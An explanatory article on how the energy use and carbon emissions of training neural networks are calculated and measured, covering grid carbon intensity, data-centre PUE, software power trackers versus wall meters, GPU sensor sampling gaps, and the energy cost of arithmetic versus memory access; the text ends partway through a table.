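# Measuring the energy and carbon cost of training neural networks, and the Green AI response

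## What determines the energy and carbon cost of a training run?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable values, its weights. Training is the search for weights that make the function's output useful, for example the right label for a photograph or a plausible next word for a sentence. The search consists of arithmetic, which specialised chips repeat an enormous number of times, and the chips run on electricity. Most power grids burn some coal or gas to generate that electricity, so training usually causes carbon dioxide emissions too. For a small image classifier the amounts are trivial. For the largest models they are not. Meta disclosed emissions of 8,930 tonnes of CO2-equivalent for its 2024 language model Llama 3.1, according to a table compiled by Raza, Zarubiieva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*. (CO2-equivalent is a common scale that converts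 other greenhouse gases, such as methane, into the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect.)

Proponents of Green AI argue that the field should judge its methods by their efficiency as well as their accuracy. Testing that argument requires figures for energy and emissions, which depend on several largely unrelated quantities. Training is only part of a model's footprint. *Toward Sustainable Generative AI* (Kim, Yoo and Chung, 2025), a review of the field, cites estimates that answering users' requests may take more than 90% of a language model's computing. But a researcher's choice of method affects training most directly, and in training one can change a single ingredient and measure the effect on energy use.

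### One training step

In each training step, the network processes one batch of examples, perhaps 256 images, and the training software then adjusts the weights once.

The step begins with the forward pass, in which the chip computes the network's output for the batch. The body of the network, called the backbone, is often dozens of layers deep and turns each image or piece of text into a list of numbers. The last layer, called the output head, converts that list into one score for each possible answer, so a network that sorts images into 1,000 classes produces 1,000 scores per image.

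Next the software computes the loss, a single number for how wrong the output was. The formula that produces it is the loss function, or training objective. For classification and for next-word prediction the standard choice is cross-entropy, which takes two operations. The softmax function first turns the scores z into probabilities p that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Cross-entropy is then the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer, k:

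L = −ln pₖ

For three classes with scores 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The loss is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is. It would grow without limit as the correct class's probability approached zero.

The backward pass works out how much each weight contributed to the loss. It starts at the scores, where the calculus is simple: the derivative of the loss with respect to each score is pᵢ − 1 for the right answer and pᵢ for every other one. The chip then carries these derivatives back through the head and the backbone by the chain rule, until every weight w has a derivative of its own. This usually takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. Last comes the weight update, which in its simplest form moves each weight a small distance against its derivative:

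w ← w − η × ∂L/∂w

The constant η, the learning rate, sets the size of the move.

The loss function accounts for very little of this arithmetic. ResNet-50, an image network, needs about four billion multiplications for one forward pass on one image. Its output head accounts for about two million of them, and softmax and cross-entropy on 1,000 scores add a few thousand operations. The head matters more in language models because it must score many thousands of word pieces. In the smallest version of Llama 3, which has eight billion weights, the head does roughly 7% of the multiplications. A new loss function can therefore barely change the electricity used per step, unless it requires a larger head or extra passes through the backbone. But it can change how many steps the network needs, so it matters whether energy is measured per step or over the whole training run.

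### From steps to kilowatt-hours

Power is the rate at which a device uses electricity, measured in watts. Energy is power multiplied by time. One watt for one second is a joule, and a thousand watts for one hour is a kilowatt-hour (kWh), or 3.6 million joules.

Suppose a team trains a network on eight graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of this work, and each GPU draws 500 watts on average for 48 hours. Together they draw 4 kilowatts and use 192 kWh. Lowering the power doesn't necessarily save energy, because the run may take longer. If the team capped each GPU at 400 watts and the run took 66 hours, it would use 211 kWh.

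The same total follows from the steps:

run energy = number of steps × energy per step

If the 48-hour run had 100,000 steps, each lasted 1.7 seconds and used about 6,900 joules. The identity is exact only when the energy per step is an average over the whole run, including the energy used while the chips wait for data or check the network on validation examples.

*Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates training emissions for AI models at scale, breaks down the energy of a step further. It divides a GPU's power by its computing speed to get the energy per operation, then multiplies by the number of operations and by a factor for delays, such as the time chips spend exchanging results. Different kinds of operation use different amounts of energy, so the number of operations alone does not determine the total.

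### Per step, per run, to target

Researchers report training energy using three measures, which can rank the same two methods differently. Energy per step is the electricity used for one weight update. Energy per run is the electricity used from the start of training to the end, whatever quality the network has reached. Energy to target is the electricity used until the network first reaches a stated quality, such as 90% accuracy.

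The invented figures below compare two loss functions on the same network and machine. Both runs use early stopping, which ends training when the validation score has not improved for a set number of passes over the data.

| | Loss A | Loss B |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per step | 100 J | 105 J |
| Steps until early stopping | 20,000 | 15,000 |
| Energy per run | 2,000 kJ | 1,575 kJ |
| Best accuracy | 92% | 90% |
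| Steps until accuracy first reaches 90% | 9,000 | 14,000 |
| Energy to 90% accuracy | 900 kJ | 1,470 kJ |

Loss A uses less energy per step, loss B uses less per run, and loss A uses less to reach the target. All three comparisons are correct. Energy per step shows how much energy a formula takes to compute on a given machine. Energy per run is the figure needed for an electricity bill or emissions report. Energy to target is usually the right figure for choosing a loss, because a run that stalls early uses less energy but also achieves less. However, the experimenter has to choose the target, and a method that never reaches it has no figure.

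Kim and colleagues point out that training emissions also vary a great deal depending on whether the researcher counts only one successful run or includes the failed runs, the data preparation and the search for good settings, such as the learning rate. If a team tries twenty settings at full length and publishes the best one, it uses about twenty times the energy of the published run.

### From kilowatt-hours to carbon dioxide

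A second identity converts the energy into emissions:

emissions = computer energy × PUE × carbon intensity

Computer energy here means the electricity used by all the computing equipment, including processors, memory and network equipment as well as GPUs. Some studies measure only the GPUs. For simplicity, the example run also includes only GPU energy, so its true total would be higher.

PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is a data centre's total electricity divided by the electricity its computers use. At a PUE of 1.2, the building uses another 0.2 kWh for cooling and for losses in power conversion and distribution for every kilowatt-hour that reaches the computers. The example run's 192 kWh becomes 230 kWh. According to Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026), the industry average is 1.52, and new large facilities routinely report 1.3 or lower. Google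 reports an average of 1.09 for its own data centres in 2025.

Researchers who rent their computers often cannot find out the data centre's PUE and have to assume a value. For training on Kaggle, an online platform that Google owns, *Energy Considerations for Large Pretrained Neural Networks* (2025) used Uptime's 2023 average of 1.58. If the runs took place in a data centre as efficient as Google's average, this assumption overstated their energy use by about 45%. It also helps to check whether a published figure includes PUE. Kim and colleagues include it in their energy formula, which gives 230 kWh for the example run, whereas a reading from the chips would give 192 kWh.

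Carbon intensity is the emissions caused by generating one kilowatt-hour, in grams of CO2-equivalent. It depends on how the local grid generates its power. According to *United States of America*, a country profile from the energy research group Ember, the US grid averaged 384 grams in 2025 and the world 458. Norway runs almost entirely on hydropower and wind, and Electricity Maps' *Electricity Grid Review 2025* gives 30 grams for the electricity consumed there. The International Energy Agency's *Electricity 2026* covers other large economies but counts only carbon dioxide, which is one reason its world average of 435 grams is lower than Ember's.

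The table applies these averages to the example run, at 230 kWh including PUE.

| Grid, 2025 average | Grams per kWh | Emissions of the example run | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 30 | 7 kg | Electricity Maps |
| European Union | 170 | 39 kg | IEA |
| United States | 384 | 88 kg | Ember |
| China | 530 | 122 kg | IEA |
| India | 695 | 160 kg | IEA |

The network, the loss, the chips and the 230 kWh are the same in every row, but emissions vary by a factor of more than 20. A run in Norway could use ten times as much electricity as the American one and still report lower emissions, 69 kg against 88 kg. A carbon figure therefore depends on both the training and the grid, and alone it cannot show which of two methods is more efficient. *A Checklist to assess the energy and carbon impacts of ML/AI applications* (2026), written for climate and weather modellers, also separates the two,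 treating energy as the primary quantity to measure, and PUE and carbon intensity as outside factors that no one measures during a run.

Comparisons within one experiment are safer. If two runs use the same data centre and the experimenter applies the same carbon intensity to both, PUE and carbon intensity cancel, so a 10% difference in emissions means a 10% difference in energy. This no longer holds if the runs took place in different regions or the software looked up a new carbon intensity for each run. Even in Norway, the grid's daily average carbon intensity ranged from 26 to 40 grams per kWh in 2025, enough to change the example run's emissions from 6 kg to 9 kg depending on the date.

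### Location-based and market-based accounting

The calculation above uses the average carbon intensity of the grid where the computers are located. Companies often publish a lower number because they have bought clean electricity by contract. Many companies use the Greenhouse Gas Protocol's standards for emissions accounting. Since 2015, its *Scope 2 Guidance* has required companies to report emissions from purchased electricity in two ways wherever contracts for clean electricity are available. The location-based figure uses the grid average. The market-based figure uses the emission rate of the electricity the company chose to buy, either through a direct contract with a generator or through certificates that give it the right to claim a particular power station's output.

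A company that ran the example in the United States and bought wind power certificates for all 230 kWh would report 88 kg under the location-based method and zero under the market-based method. The rules allow both figures. The certificates need not come from wind power generated during those 48 hours, since under the guidance the dates need only match "as close as possible", and matching over a whole year is common. Critics also doubt that the power could always have reached the buyer, or that the purchase led anyone to build a new wind farm. *Locational Marginal Emissions for Carbon-Aware Data Center Operations in Large-Scale Power Grids* (2025) calls these two objections deliverability and additionality, and also lists double counting.

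The GHG Protocol has proposed that large organisations match their certificates to their consumption hour by hour. Its *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) records low support for the idea among nearly 1,100 responses, particularly from companies and industry groups. Argus Media's *GHG Protocol faces pushback on scope 2 reforms* (2026) reported in July that a second consultation would follow later in the year and that a new standard was expected in 2027.

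The location-based figure is more useful for comparing training methods, since electricity contracts don't affect how well a method works. Neither it nor the market-based figure measures how a decision to train changes emissions. That requires a marginal rate, which measures emissions from the extra generation that the added demand causes. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026) describes a long-run version, which covers the power stations that companies build or do not build in response to a lasting change in demand.

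### Embodied emissions

Manufacturing the hardware causes emissions in addition to those from the electricity it uses. These are called embodied emissions, and Kim and colleagues also include those from constructing the data centre and disposing of the equipment. To calculate a run's share, analysts usually spread the total evenly over the machine's working life. If building the eight-GPU server emitted 2,000 kg (a round number for illustration) and the server works for four years, a 48-hour run's share is 2.7 kg.

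According to Kim and colleagues, many studies find that operation accounts for most of AI systems' emissions. Whether that holds for a particular run depends on the grid. In the United States, the 2.7 kg would add 3% to the example run's 88 kg, which is less than the uncertainty in the PUE. In Norway, it would add almost 40% to the run's emissions there.

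## How is training energy measured, and how accurate are the tools?

A training run's duration is easy to record, so nearly all the difficulty in measuring its energy is in finding the average power. Researchers look up the chip's rated power (a static estimate), run software that reads the processors' own sensors (a dynamic estimate), or plug the computer into an electricity meter.

### Static estimates

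The best-known static tool is the ML Emissions Calculator (MLCO2), a web form where the user enters the chip type, hours of use and location. It multiplies the hours by the chip's thermal design power (TDP) and then by the carbon intensity of the electricity.

TDP is the heat, in watts, that a chip gives off under a heavy, steady load. Manufacturers publish it so that engineers can design adequate cooling. Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so TDP is also roughly the most power the chip will draw, as Pathania, Bamby and colleagues explain in their survey of 21 tools, *Calculating Software's Energy Use and Carbon Emissions* (2025). But few chips work at full load for a whole run. If the eight GPUs in the earlier example, which averaged 500 watts each for 48 hours, had a TDP of 700 watts, a static estimate that assumed they always drew that much would be 269 kWh instead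 of 192 kWh, which is 40% too high.

The calculator also omits the central processor (CPU), the memory and the rest of the machine, which makes the figure too low. The two errors may offset each other, but there is no reason to expect them to be equal. Green Algorithms, another web form, adds the CPU and about 0.37 watts per gigabyte of memory. It also lets users enter how heavily the chips were used, as a percentage of capacity, and assumes 100% if they don't know.

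The main advantage of a static estimate is that it requires no access to the machine. A researcher can make one before training starts, or years later from the hardware and training time that a paper reports.

### Dynamic estimates

CodeCarbon and Carbontracker are Python packages that run alongside the training program. At regular intervals (by default, 15 seconds for CodeCarbon and 10 for Carbontracker) they read each processor's power, multiply it by the length of the interval and add the results:

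energy ≈ Σₜ powerₜ × Δt

Software tools read the GPU's on-card sensor through the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML). The command-line program nvidia-smi displays the same readings. For the CPU, the tools use Running Average Power Limit (RAPL), a set of energy counters in Intel processors, some of which also cover memory. *Calibrating Microgrid Simulations for Energy-Aware Computing Systems* (2026) cites validation studies that found RAPL accurate to within 2 watts in 95% of cases, though the accuracy depends on the workload.

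Linux normally lets only administrators read RAPL, and most rented virtual machines do not offer it. Without RAPL access, Carbontracker leaves out the CPU and memory, while CodeCarbon substitutes an estimate based on the CPU's TDP. For years CodeCarbon also estimated memory power at 3 watts per 8 gigabytes, a rule its documentation called "not satisfying".

Even if every sensor were perfectly accurate, a dynamic estimate would usually be too low, because ordinary computers have no sensors that this software can read for the fans, the storage, much of the motherboard or the losses in the power supply.

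### Meters

A meter at the wall socket covers the whole machine, including the power supply. Fischer (2025), in *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption*, used a basic plug-in meter, a type that can cost less than €10, and pointed a camera at its display so that software could read the digits. Kim and colleagues explain that data centre operators can measure a server through its built-in management controller, a rack through its power distribution unit and a building through its main meter. Each level covers more equipment than the last, but makes it harder to attribute the electricity to one training run.

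A meter reading also includes the energy the machine would have used while idle, which can be most of the total. For *How to Estimate Carbon Footprint When Training Deep Learning Models?* (2023), Bouza Heguerte, Bugeau and Lannelongue trained an image-denoising network for about 16 minutes on a server with eight GPUs. The server used 280 watt-hours (Wh) during training and 204 Wh when left idle for the same time. Someone who reserves the whole server should count all 280 Wh, but if the server would have been on anyway, the run added only 76 Wh.

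| Method | Source of the power figure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Static estimate | Rated power from a list | Changes in load; often the CPU and memory; the rest of the machine |
| Dynamic estimate | Sensors in the GPU and CPU, usually with a formula for memory | Fans, storage, power-supply losses; sometimes the CPU |
| Wall meter | The machine's total electricity | The building's cooling and power distribution (PUE); any split between programs |

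### Gaps in the GPU's power readings

GPUs often use most of the electricity that varies during training, so estimates of that varying use depend heavily on NVIDIA's power sensor. In *Part-Time Power Measurements*, Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023) tested the sensor on more than 70 GPUs from 12 generations of chip design, using a program that switched each chip between high and low power at regular intervals. For the cards in their own laboratory, they also measured the actual power 5,000 times a second with a device placed between the power supply and the card.

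In tests, the error of the power sensor on NVIDIA cards was proportional to the power drawn. NVIDIA's documentation lists the sensor as accurate to within 5 watts, but most cards were off by up to about 5%, which is 35 watts for a card drawing 700 watts. The sensor calculates the current from the voltage across a small resistor, and the resistors differ slightly from card to card. On any one card, however, the reported power rose and fell almost exactly in line with the actual power.

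The other problem is that the sensor can miss much of the running time. The A100 and H100, two data-centre GPUs that AI developers have used widely, update their reading every 100 milliseconds but average over only 25 of them, so the sensor samples just 25% of the running time. On the H100, this applies to the "instant" reading, while the default reading is an average over the previous second. On NVIDIA's later Grace Hopper chip, the windows were even shorter, at 20 milliseconds for the GPU and 10 for the CPU.

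The timing of the 25-millisecond measurement windows matters when a GPU's power draw varies, but not when it is constant. Suppose each training step takes exactly 100 milliseconds. The GPU computes for the first 50 at 400 watts, then waits for data for the other 50 at 100 watts, so its true average is 250 watts. If every window falls in the computing half, the software will report 400 watts, which is 60% too high. If every window falls in the waiting half, it will report 100 watts, which is 60% too low. The user cannot control this because the timing of the windows depends on when the machine started up. If each step took 103 milliseconds instead, the windows would move through the whole step about every 3.5 seconds, and the reported average would soon approach 250 watts.

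Measurements of short workloads are less accurate because they include too few readings for such errors to average out. A 200-millisecond job produces about two readings. On cards that report an average over the previous second, both would mostly reflect what the GPU was doing before the job began. According to *PowerSensor3* (2025), which describes an open-source measuring device, researchers often make short GPU programs run several orders of magnitude longer to collect enough readings.

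Yang and colleagues recommend a similar approach. The researcher runs the program at least 32 times in a row, or for at least five seconds, and adds eight short delays so that the measurement windows fall on different parts of it. The researcher repeats this in four trials, discards the readings taken while the power was still rising, and shifts the rest to line them up with the GPU's activity. Across nine programs, including ResNet-50 and the language model BERT, the average error was 39% when each program was run once and the readings were left uncorrected, and 5% with the recommended method. The largest reduction was 65 percentage points. The remaining 5% matched the error of each card's sensor.

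The 39% figure should not be applied to a training run that lasts for hours, because such a run repeats nearly the same step many thousands of times and so already includes most of the repetition that Yang and colleagues recommend. The risk of a large error is greater when someone measures a few steps and scales up the result to estimate the whole run.

### Energy counters

Some GPUs also keep a running total of the energy they have used, in thousandths of a joule. Software reads the total before and after a piece of work and subtracts. This avoids the errors caused by checking the power too rarely or missing a reading. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) uses this running total as its main measure because power readings averaged over one second cannot capture very short periods of work.

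It is less clear whether a counter also includes the energy used between the sensor's windows. *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026), a study of training that reuses batches of data, treats the counter as exact for its purposes. *Optimizing CUDA like a Human* (2026), which describes a system for improving GPU programs, applies Yang and colleagues' 25% finding to the counter and warns against relying on the raw figure. The second view is safer, since a running total can be no more complete than the measurements it adds up. But Yang and colleagues tested the power readings, not the counter, so their results do not settle the question.

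When comparing two programs, *Optimizing CUDA like a Human* subtracts the GPU's idle power, about 77 watts on its A100, and measures them one after the other in a single session because the baseline drifts.

Many academic groups cannot use an energy counter. In *Minibatch persistency, eight years later*, the researchers' workstation cards lacked one, though the data-centre cards had it. Their software therefore switches to power readings when necessary and records the method next to every energy figure. It also rejects readings of zero, since a broken counter could otherwise make a training method look extremely efficient.

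### How far the estimates are from a meter

Fischer compared static and dynamic estimates with readings from a wall meter on one workstation with an Intel i9-13900K CPU and an NVIDIA RTX 4090 GPU. He ran 30 image classifiers for two minutes each and 20 language models for 15 minutes each, and averaged three runs. The models ranged from about 2 million to 23 billion weights.

The dynamic estimate, from CodeCarbon 3.0.1, followed the differences between models fairly well but was always too low, typically by 20–30%. The static estimate assumed 300 watts for every model, so it was too high for small models and too low for large ones, by up to about 40% in each case. The machine drew 534 watts with the most demanding language model.

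Part of the static error came from the 300-watt figure Fischer took from the ML Emissions Calculator for the RTX 4090, which NVIDIA rates at 450 watts. Still, no single wattage could have fitted all 50 models. With 450, the estimate for the most demanding model would have been about 16% too low instead of 44%, but the estimates for small models would have been even further above the meter readings.

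When Fischer ran the image classifiers on the CPU alone, the errors were more than ten times as large for nearly all models. However, he reports these errors in joules per 1,000 images, and a CPU takes much longer than a GPU to process the images, so the percentage errors may not have grown by the same factor.

Fischer measured inference, which is running already trained models, rather than training. The dynamic error should have the same direction in training, because the software leaves out the same parts of the machine, but its size may differ. Training usually keeps a GPU busy with large batches, so the fans and other parts may account for a smaller share of the total. A run that often waits for data could have a larger error.

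Kocher, Wassermann and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks*, trained 500 image networks on one GPU of a server with four H100s and compared nvidia-smi with a calibrated meter on the server's power supplies. For whole training runs, the correlation between the two was 0.99, where 1 would mean they rose and fell exactly together. For single epochs (one pass through the training data, about 12 seconds on average), it was 0.64. In 39% of the epochs, nvidia-smi returned ten readings or fewer, although the software was set to request ten per second. When Kocher and colleagues read NVML directly in a smaller follow-up test, the correlation for single epochs rose to 0.99, so the problem was in the command-line program, not the sensor.

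A high correlation does not mean that the totals are right, since a tool that always reported half the true energy would also have a correlation of 1. In the same follow-up tests, CodeCarbon's total was about 10% below the meter's, and the gap stayed fairly constant. The gap was this small partly by chance. CodeCarbon's rule for memory assigned 750 watts to the server's 2,000 gigabytes, but the memory actually drew about 12 watts. This excess offset most of the roughly 800 watts used by parts of the server for which the software had no sensor. Kocher and colleagues suggest measuring those parts once through the server's management controller and adding the result, which reduced the largest error to between 6.6% and 8.9%.

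Bouza Heguerte and colleagues compared seven tools in 2023, when CodeCarbon and similar tools were less mature. They trained a denoising network for 80 epochs on several machines. The table gives the energy in kilowatt-hours for the three machines that had meters, not adjusted for power usage effectiveness (PUE).

| Tool | Server, eight GPUs | Server, three GPUs | Personal computer, one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
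| Wall meter | 2.10 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| CodeCarbon (whole machine) | 1.69 | 0.79 | 0.35 |
| Carbontracker | 1.35 | 0.75 | 0.34 |
| Experiment-Impact-Tracker | 1.32 | 0.74 | not available |
| Eco2AI (whole machine) | 1.10 | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| Green Algorithms | 1.15 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| ML Emissions Calculator | 4.80 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Cumulator | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.46 |

The tools disagree mostly because they count different things. On the eight-GPU server, the GPUs worked at 14% of capacity on average, but the ML Emissions Calculator assumes full power, so its figure was more than twice the meter's. Cumulator counts one GPU however many the machine has. Eco2AI and Experiment-Impact-Tracker are meant to count only the training program's energy use, so their figures should be lower than the meter's. The figures are from single runs, although the researchers repeated the experiment on two of the machines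 to check that the results were consistent.

The tools used little energy. Running one tracker typically added about 1% to energy use, though Eco2AI added 3.5%. Running all seven at once added about 7%.

### What newer versions of CodeCarbon change

Bouza Heguerte and colleagues criticised CodeCarbon for assuming that a CPU runs at 50% of its TDP when RAPL is unavailable. The current software estimates the CPU's power from its measured load instead. According to the documentation, the formula depends on whether the user wants the energy of the whole machine or only the training program's share. For the whole machine, estimated power follows a cubic curve and never falls below 10% of the maximum. For the program's share, it rises in a straight line from zero. Two researchers with identical computers could therefore get different CPU figures for the same training run if they chose different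 settings.

Later CodeCarbon documentation estimates memory power at about 5 watts per installed module, regardless of capacity, so a server with 32 modules would be assigned 160 watts. This is more realistic than 750 watts for Kocher and colleagues' server, but it removes most of the overestimate that had offset the power of components the tool leaves out. A better memory estimate could therefore push the total further below the metered value.

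CodeCarbon has also changed how it reads RAPL. According to its *RAPL Metrics*, the software now removes duplicate counters and avoids counting the energy of the CPU's cores twice. It also leaves memory out of the CPU figure by default. CodeCarbon's release notes (2025) list a further RAPL fix in version 3.1.0, released in November, after Fischer's test.

CodeCarbon still attributes all of a shared GPU's energy to each user's run, even when the user asks for only the program's share. The changes to its CPU and memory estimates also don't account for fans or power-supply losses. Since an update can change the figure for an identical run, a paper that reports CodeCarbon results should give the version and settings.

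### Which errors cancel in a comparison

An error of 20% matters a great deal for reporting a run's emissions, but it may not matter at all for finding out which of two training methods uses less energy. If a tool has a constant bias, such as reporting 80% of the true energy for both runs, it will still give the right ratio between them. If the bias varies with the workload, so that the tool reports 65% for one run and 77% for the other, the ratio will be wrong.

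The parts that software leaves out often draw a fairly steady number of watts, which can produce either kind of bias. Suppose that a machine draws an average of P watts for t hours, and the software misses m of those watts. The true energy is t × P, but the software reports t × (P − m). For runs A and B, the ratio of the reported energies is:

(t_A / t_B) × (P_A − m) / (P_B − m)

If both runs draw the same average power, the second fraction equals 1 and the reported ratio is correct, even if one run takes much longer. If they draw different power, the ratio is wrong. For example, if run A draws 500 watts for 10 hours, run B draws 600 watts for 8 hours, and the software misses 100 watts of each, it will report 4 kWh for both, but A used 5 kWh and B used 4.8 kWh.

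Bouza Heguerte and colleagues trained the denoising network for 10 epochs on the eight-GPU server with three batch sizes and recorded the energy with both CodeCarbon and the meter. The last column below is the difference between the two readings divided by the running time.

| Batch size | Time (min) | Meter (Wh) | CodeCarbon (Wh) | CodeCarbon's share | Missing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 25.9 | 391 | 252 | 64% | 322 W |
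| 64 | 16.5 | 280 | 184 | 66% | 351 W |
| 128 | 10.5 | 320 | 246 | 77% | 423 W |

According to the meter, training with a batch size of 128 used 18% less energy than with 32. CodeCarbon showed a saving of only 2% because it did not count some of the server's power, and the run with a batch size of 32 drew that power for more than twice as long. The uncounted power varied by about 100 watts across the three runs, while the server's total power doubled.

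Saving the network's weights ten times during a run instead of once hardly changed the power. CodeCarbon reported 161 and 160 Wh, while the meter showed 206 Wh for both runs, so the tool captured about 78% of the measured energy each time. Replacing one loss function with another is usually closer to this case than to a change of batch size, since the backbone, batch and machine stay the same. CodeCarbon, which researchers have used for such experiments, can then rank the loss functions reliably even if its totals are too low. The exception is a loss that changes how hard the GPU works, for example by adding calculations on the CPU while the GPU waits.

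Software misses a larger share of a machine's power when the machine is doing little. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Convolutions on Energy-constrained CPUs* (Galvez, Cassagne and colleagues, 2025) compared the processors' own readings with those from a meter at the socket on several small computers. The processors' readings were more than 50% too low when the computers were idle and 10–30% too low when they were working. If one method leaves the machine idle between steps and another does not, the software will make the first look more efficient than it is.

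A constant sensor bias cancels out of a comparison between two runs only if both use the same card. Yang and colleagues found no pattern in the sensor errors by model or manufacturer, so two cards of the same type can be wrong in opposite directions. If one reads 5% too high and the other 5% too low, the first will appear to use about 10% more energy for identical work. Many shared computing clusters assign whichever card is free, so researchers comparing two loss functions there should run both on the same card or repeat each on several cards.

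## How much energy do different mathematical operations use?

Researchers often measure how much computation a network needs by counting its floating-point operations, or FLOPs. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in floating-point format, the computer's version of scientific notation. The Green AI proposal adopted this count partly because it is the same on every machine, but the electricity used varies between machines. On NVIDIA's A100, a FLOP in one part of the chip uses about 18 times as much energy as a FLOP in another, and fetching one number from memory can use as much energy as hundreds of FLOPs. A new loss or activation function changes the mix of operations, so its effect on energy use depends on these differences.

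### Arithmetic and number formats

The most widely quoted figures come from a 2014 talk by Mark Horowitz, an electrical engineer at Stanford University, and describe chips made with a 45-nanometre process that was already several years old. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026) restates them as 0.4 to 3.7 picojoules (pJ, trillionths of a joule) for a floating-point operation, 10 to 100 pJ for a read from cache (small, fast memory on the processor), and 1,300 to 2,600 pJ for a 64-bit read from DRAM (memory on separate chips). *Dark Memory and Accelerator-Rich System Optimization in the Dark Silicon Era* (2016) gives a fuller set of figures for the same process.

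| Operation (45 nm) | 16-bit integer | 64-bit floating point |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.18 pJ | 5 pJ |
| Multiplication | 0.62 pJ | 20 pJ |
| Read from a 16-word register file | 0.12 pJ | 0.34 pJ |
| Read from a 32,000-word on-chip memory | 11 pJ | 47 pJ |
| Read from DRAM | 640 pJ | 2,560 pJ |

Multiplication uses three to four times as much energy as addition in both formats. A multiplier combines every binary digit of one number with every digit of the other, so its circuitry grows roughly with the square of the number's length, while an adder's grows in proportion to the length.

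The number format makes a larger difference, about 30-fold between the two columns. Part of this comes from the number of bits and part from the floating-point format itself, since the circuit must line up two numbers of different sizes before it can add them. *Customizing Number Representation and Precision* (2022) isolates the effect of the format by comparing circuit designs for numbers with the same number of bits on a 28-nanometre process. A 32-bit floating-point addition used 27 times as much energy as a 32-bit integer addition, and a floating-point multiplication used 11 times as much as an integer multiplication. Training still relies mostly on floating-point numbers, because its derivatives range from very large to very small, but developers now usually do most of the multiplications in 16 bits instead of 32.

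### Moving data

The bottom row of the table matters more than the top two because reading a 16-bit number from DRAM uses as much energy as about 1,000 16-bit multiplications. Newer manufacturing processes have reduced the energy needed for arithmetic but not for memory access. According to *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation*, a 32-bit floating-point operation uses about 1.3 pJ on a 7-nanometre chip, but a 64-bit read from ordinary server memory still uses about 1,300 pJ.

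The energy a calculation uses depends on how often the chip can reuse a number after fetching it. Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a neural network's arithmetic, reuses its numbers many times, because each entry of one matrix is multiplied by every entry in a row or column of the other. An operation that uses each number only once, such as adding two matrices, needs a memory access for nearly every FLOP.

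### Matrix units and vector units

Reuse also explains why the same arithmetic uses more energy in some parts of a chip than in others. A processor has to fetch and decode an instruction, read the inputs from its registers and write back the result, and these steps can use more energy than the arithmetic. In *Architectures for the AI Era*, a talk on Google's AI chips, Jouppi (2025) says this overhead is the dominant use of energy in matrix multiplication on ordinary processors. Google reduced it with a grid of 256 by 256 multipliers that pass numbers directly to their neighbours. The grid uses each fetched number more than 100 times and cuts the overhead per operation more than tenfold.

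Recent NVIDIA GPUs contain similar matrix units alongside their older vector units, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once. The matrix units can only multiply matrices and add up the products, so activation functions, normalisation, weight updates and the loss run on the vector units.

### Measuring one instruction on a real GPU

Horowitz's figures describe circuits. In *Verified Instruction-Level Energy Consumption Measurement for NVIDIA GPUs* (2020), Arafa, ElWazir and colleagues measured how much energy individual instructions use on finished GPUs. They ran a loop a million times with five copies of an instruction inside it, then ran the loop without them. They subtracted the second energy reading from the first and divided by the number of instructions. On one of their four GPUs, they checked the results against a meter they had built, and the average error was about 6%.

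These measurements are relevant to the loss function because softmax uses exponentials and cross-entropy uses a logarithm. On a GTX 1080 Ti, an exponential used about 17 times as much energy as an addition, and a logarithm about 12 times. On the newer Titan RTX, the ratios were 25 and 77. A smaller number format saves energy only if the hardware handles it efficiently. On every GPU that supported both formats, a 16-bit addition used more energy than a 32-bit one.

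The absolute figures are far higher than picojoules because only one thread was running on the whole GPU. Even the ratios between operations are unreliable. On the Titan V, the energy reading for an addition was so close to zero that the exponential appeared to use nearly 400 times as much.

One weakness of this method is that every test loop also runs instructions other than the one being measured. Tran, Maiterth and colleagues (2026), in *Wattchmen*, wrote 90 test programs for 90 instructions, counted how often each instruction ran in each program, and solved the resulting 90 equations for the energy of each instruction. Adding up these energies predicted the consumption of 16 real programs with an average error of 14% on the V100 GPU, 11% on the A100 and 12% on the H100.

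Tran and colleagues also tested an older tool, AccelWattch, whose developers had validated it on a V100. The V100s they used were in another data centre and had a higher power limit and a faster top clock speed. AccelWattch's average error on them was 32%, twice what its developers had reported. A table of energy per operation may therefore be wrong even for another chip of the same model.

### TokenJoule: adding up a training step

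Karfakis, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TokenJoule*, apply such prices to whole training steps of language models. Their model is:

E = Σᵢ Nᵢeᵢ + P_static × T

Nᵢ is the amount of activity of type i, measured in FLOPs or bytes moved, and eᵢ is the energy per unit. P_static is the power the GPU draws when idle, and T is the duration of the step. The A100 in an earlier example drew about 77 watts when idle, so for a GPU that averages 500 watts, the static term would be about 15% of its energy. For a GPU that spends most of its time waiting for data, it would be most of the total.

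Karfakis and colleagues took their unit prices for the A100 from tests that another group published in 2025.

| Activity on an A100 | Energy |
|---|---|
| One 16-bit FLOP on a matrix unit | 0.70 pJ |
| One 16-bit FLOP on a vector unit | 12.97 pJ |
| One byte from the memory inside a core | 12.72 pJ |
| One byte from the shared L2 cache | 37.68 pJ |
| One byte from high-bandwidth memory (HBM) | 104.88 pJ |

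HBM is DRAM that sits next to the processor in the same package. Fetching a byte from HBM uses roughly three times as much energy as fetching one from the L2 cache and eight times as much as fetching one from a core's own memory. Fetching one 16-bit number from HBM uses as much energy as 300 matrix FLOPs.

These energy figures show how misleading a FLOP count can be. Suppose a GPU multiplies two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, then adds two of the same size. Each time, it reads both matrices from HBM and writes the result back.

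| | Multiplying | Adding |
|---|---|---|
| FLOPs | 137 billion | 17 million |
| Energy for arithmetic | 96 mJ | 0.2 mJ |
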